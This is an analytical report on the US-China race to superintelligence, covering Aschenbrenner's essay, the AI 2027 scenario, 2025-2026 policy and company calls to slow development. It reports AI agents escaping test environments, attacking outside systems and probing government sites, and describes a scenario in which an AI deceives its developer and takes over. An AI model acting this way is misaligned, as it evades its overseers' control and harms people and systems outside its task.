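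His case against a treaty is stronger than a general distrust of China. He notes that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so cheating could not give either one a decisive advantage, whereas a few months' lead in superintelligence might. But he also expects the largest training projects to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and a country would struggle to hide a new one of that size. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a country secretly switching its existing data centres to the forbidden work.

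Nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for the plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, because America's early lead did not bring the Soviet Union to an agreement. Aschenbrenner says America took this path with nuclear weapons and that no other has been shown to work. But America offered a plan for international control in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped to negotiate, came in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. A large lead would also be dangerous, since Aschenbrenner himself expects a country that is losing the race to be tempted to attack its rival's data centres.

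Money could also explain some of his conduct. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, and he wrote in the essay that he had already bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia. But an investor who sincerely believed that superintelligence was near would have made the same bets.

### Washington's race and Aschenbrenner's

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought.

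The commission could have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, who had predicted five months earlier that the government would run such a project. His essay was also circulating among people close to the incoming president, whose daughter Ivanka Trump had publicly recommended it that September. But this shows only that commissioners could have read it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also older than the essay, since Altman had used it when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015.

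Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave Reuters a more traditional reason. He said countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This resembles the second step of Aschenbrenner's argument but doesn't depend on the fifth, the danger that superintelligence could escape control. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military, so he may have had a commercial interest in such a programme.

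Vice President JD Vance went further in a speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the third summit in the series begun at Bletchley Park. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips, and said that AI "will never replace human beings." The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

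Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted Vance as saying that safety worries would not all "go out the window". But Vance thought AI would never replace people, so he did not share Aschenbrenner's picture of machines that make human soldiers and scientists obsolete. He wanted America to lead for the sake of jobs, industry and security. Tri States Public Radio (2025) reported that after the speech, America and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while China signed it.

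The government's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. In its introduction, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan included faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations, but also research on understanding and controlling AI systems and tests of whether the most advanced models endanger national security.

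Sacks is the clearest example of someone who wanted America to win the race but did not accept the warning. In August 2025 he wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading model had not used its intelligence to improve itself and leave the others behind, and competing models had stayed close together. If he was right, a lead of a few months would not be decisive, and Aschenbrenner's main reason for racing would be wrong.

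Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 he ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and described it as comparable in urgency and ambition. The order did not call for a crash effort to build superintelligence, which was Aschenbrenner's goal.

Trump's decisions on chips are better evidence of what his administration believed. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra (2025), who spoke for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its most powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. That reasoning makes sense if the two countries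 are competing for market share, but the sales would be reckless if the winner could disarm the loser.

American officials were still describing a race in the summer of 2026. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. The Dialog's *Magnificent humanity* reports that Vance, commenting on Pope Leo's encyclical about AI, said Trump wanted to win the race because AI mattered to the economy and the military. Vance also said the government was trying to balance safety against innovation.

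These statements present China as the danger and AI as the prize. American policy was already moving in this direction before *Situational Awareness* appeared. In 2021, a commission chaired by Schmidt urged America to win the AI competition with China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Aschenbrenner may have persuaded some officials that the contest was more urgent, but there is little evidence that America would have stayed out of it without him. A commissioner's drafts or emails could show otherwise.

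### *AI 2027* and the readers it reached

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as a concrete scenario that they hoped would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. As in Aschenbrenner's argument, superintelligence may arrive within a few years and China may be close behind. Aschenbrenner argues that the winning country can use its lead to stay safe, but in *AI 2027* the winner can lose control of its own AI.

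The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In October 2027 it discovers that its best AI has been deceiving it, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to choose whether to slow down, knowing that a Chinese competitor is not far behind. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay on this kind of writing, quotes the scenario's explanation that OpenBrain's leaders think they must continue "or they will catastrophically lose to China". In one ending they continue, and by 2030 the AIs have taken over and killed everyone. In the other they slow down long enough to keep the AIs under human control.

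*AI 2027* was meant mainly as a forecast, so it described the threat vividly but gave much less advice about how to avoid it. Even in the happier ending, America uses its lead to make its AI safe but still builds superintelligence. A reader could reasonably take this as support for Aschenbrenner's plan.

The paper's best-known reader was Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he had read the paper and was worried, particularly about cybersecurity, but did not know whether a pause was possible. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Pethokoukis, *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, 2025).

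Some people who had hoped the scenario would win support for a pause took this as a failure. Others were encouraged that a vice president had discussed a pause at all without ruling it out. His answer resembles that of a player in an assurance game. *AI 2027* can't have persuaded Vance to race, because he gave his Paris speech two months before it appeared. The scenario may have made him more worried about AI without giving him a reason to trust China.

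James Pethokoukis, who quoted the interview in his newsletter, had also read the scenario, and he drew arguments for both speed and diplomacy from its warning. He opposed a pre-emptive pause and wanted American companies to keep pushing forward, but he urged American leaders to start talking to China about superintelligence at once.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it had attracted far more attention than he expected, most of it positive. But he thought the title had led many readers to focus on the year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, the date he thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after, was 2028. He later moved it to about 2030, but still gave it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland also puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would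 kill all humans below 50%, so he thinks extinction is less certain than the story makes it appear.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. The scenario's predictions about China were less accurate. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and tries hard to obtain computing power. Lifland and his co-authors, who say they are not experts on China, thought they would probably have heard if this had happened.

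The group published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, this time describing what they wanted governments to do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's aim as replacing a breakneck race with about a decade of slower, open development.

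According to Axios, Kokotajlo's group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable therefore doesn't have to lead to racing, as long as people think they can still affect when it arrives. But the group doesn't build AI, so its members never had to choose between delaying superintelligence and building it first. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who read *Plan A* become more willing to slow down than those who read *AI 2027*. That comparison would show how much difference it makes to include a remedy with a warning.

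### Can talk of a race start one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. A government that believes it is behind may rush and neglect safety, and its rival may see the rush as proof of hostile intentions. They wanted people to describe AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

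Some critics think that superintelligence forecasts encourage a race. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* said that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help make it real by describing it. If so, *AI 2027* backfired, since it was meant to prevent a race.

The mechanism is plausible but hard to demonstrate. The nationalist article in GovAI's survey experiment had little effect on the public, but officials might respond differently. Better evidence would be Chinese planners citing the American commission's Manhattan Project proposal when asking for more money.

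In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by removing rules on AI to stay ahead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules to gain a lead may therefore lose the lead within months and still be without the rules. He also argues that clear regulation can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI would make it easier for hostile groups to develop biological weapons.

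The shrinking gap weakens Aschenbrenner's case too, since he wanted a lead of about two years to leave time for safety work. But it can also support fears about a pause, because a rival only slightly behind can overtake sooner.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that America was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. China is plainly competing for commercial advantage, as its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 shows.

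There is much less evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the idea of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence had little support, and that believing in it could bring about the race Americans feared. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He described an effort that extends from chips and data centres to everyday applications.

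China's public plans are consistent with his view. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and said that AI had to remain safe, reliable and controllable. Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, with targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets for using AI throughout the economy without building anything smarter than a person.

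Chinese leaders have also called for international rules. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition at Davos in January 2025. Three days after America published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But such statements are easy to make, and a government with a secret superintelligence programme might make them too. The country that is behind also gains more from rules that would slow the leader.

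Spending and organisation are harder to disguise. Lifland and colleagues think that China has roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power, and have seen no sign that the state has combined its companies' efforts. But these clues can't rule out a hidden project, any more than Peierls's clues about German nuclear research could.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has described artificial general intelligence as its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that his company ultimately aimed for artificial superintelligence. Chinese companies could be racing even though Beijing has no programme to build such systems, since American companies also began pursuing them without a government programme. But the lack of one in Beijing means that Aschenbrenner's main fear, an all-out effort by the Chinese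 state, had not visibly come true two years after he wrote about it.

### What America could lose by slowing down alone

People can reject a unilateral pause without showing that Beijing wants superintelligence or is racing to build it. Chinese companies might build it while competing for customers, and the government could then take control of it. China might also gain enough economic and military power from less capable AI to worry other countries. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

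Chinese models are now close enough to American ones that this argument deserves an answer. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on a combined index of AI tests. They suspected that the real gap was larger, because a four-month gap would imply that a Chinese model had matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they doubted that any had. *The Record* reported in November that Republican House committee chairs were alarmed by how many American companies had adopted Chinese models. The companies liked the models because they were cheap and easy to customise.

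Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a large enough lead to allow a six-month delay. If American laboratories stopped for that long while Chinese developers kept their present speed, a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit, and an eight-month lead would shrink to two months.

But Chinese developers might slow down during an American pause. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that some of their models closely copied American designs and that China could catch up mainly by stealing American ideas. To the extent that he is right, a pause would leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy, though they could still build on their own discoveries. The two months in the example are therefore closer to the worst case than to a forecast.

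America could also try to extend its lead without making its own laboratories hurry. Chhabra's proposal to restrict chips would do this by slowing China down, which could leave American developers more time for safety. The restrictions would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because it competes with Chinese companies. And they may convince Beijing that America wants to keep China behind permanently, which would make a later agreement harder.

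Vance's doubt about whether China would also pause remains the best reason for America not to stop alone, but it is a much weaker reason not to seek an agreement. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms-control deal between the two countries. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which reported their appeal, recommended that America use its existing talks with China on AI to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to check that each side follows them.

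## September 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

In one week in September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, the heads of the largest companies called for slower development, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Over the summer, companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. It is therefore hard to tell which reactions the warnings caused and which the incidents would have caused on their own.

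| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agrees with him about the danger |
| 11 September | News reports say Sam Altman has discussed a joint pause with rival companies |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Elon Musk support it |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax |
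| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second training pause of the year |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House |

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly" and left the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build self-improving superintelligence.

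Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future ones.

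Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the threat, but Coxon left while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Coxon was not a fatalist. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that he thought the summer's incidents could prompt companies to coordinate, although a global race might still be hard to avoid. Hubinger presumably thinks he can reduce the danger more from inside Anthropic. He may also value his senior job there, and his reply doesn't show which reason matters more.

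Other researchers soon gave warnings too. Two days after the resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that people will mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold is right that the figure is not a measurement. It is good evidence of what a senior employee believed, but a poor basis for deciding how much to slow AI development.

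### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". He means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, not that they should stop training models.

He gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the summer's incidents. They did little economic damage, but he fears that more capable agents with equally bad aims could do far more. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

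Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

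This is a good argument against stopping in 2023 only to do alignment research. But the pause letter also called for time to create shared safety rules and new regulators, and governments could have worked on those without more powerful models. The argument also gives no clear date for slowing down. A developer could always say that researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's, until the models are too dangerous to study safely. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that now is the right time, although this relies on his own judgment.

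He also attaches a condition. He wants companies to gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead in AI, because he thinks that leaving the technology to authoritarian governments would be dangerous too. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act | Situation by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's | One company can do this alone | Evaluators were working at Anthropic and OpenAI |
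| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with legal support from governments | Companies had signed general promises, but no limits on speed |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

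The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026) explains that the second step needs governments because companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

A single company can take only the first step on its own, and that step doesn't slow anything down by itself. An evaluator can report that a company is rushing but can't make it slow down. Amodei values the step mainly because it would let others verify later promises to slow down, which could matter a great deal if the companies are in an assurance game. Because Anthropic controls only the first step, it can be confident of carrying that step out but unsure that the whole plan will work.

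### Executives, legislators and the president

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis had already said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined.

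This shift began before Amodei's essay. In July, employees of several companies had asked for ways to slow automated AI research. The day before the essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

Still, the endorsements posted during those nine hours may have weakened the belief that nobody else will slow down, which private worry could not do. An executive who holds that belief has little reason to slow down, and each endorsement gave the others a reason to doubt it. But the endorsements committed nobody to a particular speed, and an executive who intended to keep racing could have written the same posts.

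Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by December.

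In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That brought him closer to Amodei, who was by then proposing a legal speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Casar still wants to outlaw superintelligence, while Amodei thinks people can build it safely.

Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, writing that an AI takeover and the destruction of humanity were "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

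Trump had more power than any company head to make restraint work, because he could ask Congress for binding rules and negotiate with China. A lack of options therefore can't explain his response. The hypothesis that threatened people take whatever action seems open to them could still be right if he felt no threat.

His administration had already spent 2025 promising to win the race with China. The September warnings may have made him angrier, but he was not cautious before them, so his response is not a clear case of backfire.

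### Fear, disbelief or politics?

Trump's posts show anger at the messenger, which is one mark of fear control. But fear control requires fear, and nothing he published shows that he was afraid. People also get angry at warnings they think are false, especially when the warnings threaten something they want.

A simpler explanation is that Trump does not believe the warnings. He told an audience of technology executives by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", and he has also called climate change a hoax. His adviser David Sacks had rejected the most alarming forecasts a year earlier, so Trump was hearing the same view from people he trusted.

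Political strategy would also explain the posts. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and sees calls for restraint as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Midterm elections were less than two months away, AI had become a political liability, and share prices slipped on the morning of his posts as investors considered that construction might slow. Trump would have had these reasons to deny the danger in public even if he privately took it seriously.

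His government's actions don't settle the question either. He had issued an order on AI oversight in June, and the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. In late September the White House took steps to set up the incident hotline with China. These actions suggest that he saw some real danger in AI, but he could have worried about hacking and still found the idea of human extinction absurd. The ban may also have been partly due to his administration's quarrels with Anthropic.

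Public statements alone cannot show which of the three explanations is right. Private records can reveal more, as Ronald Reagan's diary does when it records that the nuclear war film *The Day After* depressed him. Similar evidence about Trump might come from a private briefing, a diary or an adviser's notes. Strategy would be the best explanation if the evidence showed that he accepted the danger but kept denying it for electoral reasons, and disbelief would be the best explanation if it showed that he dismissed the briefing.

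On 29 September Trump brought technology leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests the signatories expected no legal penalties. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as a sign that the companies had accepted responsibility.

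The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Many researchers use that term for the kind of AI they think could kill everyone, but he evidently found it appealing.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 came three weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot have caused it. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

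The second pause is harder to interpret because it began eight days after Amodei's essay. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with agents that had behaved unexpectedly towards government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's own report attributed the pause to a separate escape on 20 September. In both accounts, the company was responding to an incident.

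OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company gives 1 October as the end of the pause and says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

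The warnings may still have affected how OpenAI handled the incident. Every large competitor had just said that speed matters less than safety, which would have made stopping for 11 days less embarrassing and carrying on harder to explain. But the August pause is the best available evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the warnings, and it suggests that an incident was enough to make the company stop.

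Anthropic delayed training in November, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. This makes it better evidence that concern can slow a company without an immediate emergency. But Amodei had published the most prominent call for slowing down, so he also had his credibility to protect.

### Evaluators, declarations and new models

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings before publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI let in outside assessors the following month.

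Companies could take this step without one another, and it advanced furthest. The second step produced mainly declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, although both companies had signed the White House accord.

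Shared alerts could help companies learn from one another's failures, but they would not assure a company that its rivals had slowed down, which was the purpose of the second step.

On 23 November the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). By early December the framework was still only a proposal, and Guterres cannot make China or the United States accept it.

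Meanwhile the companies kept releasing better models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November and reported that it completed 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a professional. That was about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched before Amodei's essay. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one OpenAI had held back.

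These releases are consistent with Amodei's promise, because he had said that progress would still seem fast. But they make the promise hard to check. When a company's models are improving quickly, outsiders cannot tell whether it has slowed down.

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which turned the first step and parts of the second into proposals for American law. Companies would have to assess risks and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although in January he had said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined. He may have been distinguishing a pause that China would observe from one it would ignore.

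Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if a leading company kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

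Anthropic's postponed training run gains much less time by this estimate. Starting six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are uncertain medians, and the people who built the model want a much longer slowdown. If the figures are even roughly right, a company can make a visible sacrifice for safety and delay dangerous capabilities very little.

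### Can the companies police themselves?

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, a power METR lacks. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

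That plan shows how awkward the company's position is. In its leaked prospectus, the company described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share sale, saying it wanted to be able to "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

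METR's first reports from inside Anthropic support both sides of this dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

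On the same day, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. Readers know METR's main conclusions but can't examine much of the evidence behind them, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

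Amodei would reply to Karpf that he, too, wants legal force. In September he asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and his November proposals would give the state the power to say no. Until Congress passes something like those proposals, Karpf's objection stands, because a company can ignore evaluators' findings it dislikes.

### Would slowing down be a gift to China?

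Trump objected that restraint would let China overtake America. Amodei answers that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills meant to do this, including the Chip Security Act. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which predates the essay, bases the same argument on democratic countries' large advantage in computing power.

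In August, Lifland and his colleagues cited an estimate that America leads China by only about four months. If that is right and China keeps its present speed, American companies could gain at most four months without losing the lead, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

Unless the real gap is larger or Chinese companies slow down too, he needs either export controls that hold China back considerably or an agreement with Beijing, and the controls may make an agreement harder. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the plan a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese official could reasonably be suspicious of an appeal for joint restraint on the condition that America stays ahead.

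Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks which abilities the lead would have to cover, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, America might not be able to control it either.

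Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks safe superintelligence will take many years of slower development, and that America cannot slow down for that long on its own, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race no matter what America offered, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

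Under that plan, America would lose part of its lead if the talks fail, and a four-month lead leaves little time for negotiations. Amodei's plan avoids this risk by continuing development, but it gives China less reason to believe that America would ever stop. The hotline is an easier first step, since each country can report an accident without slowing down.
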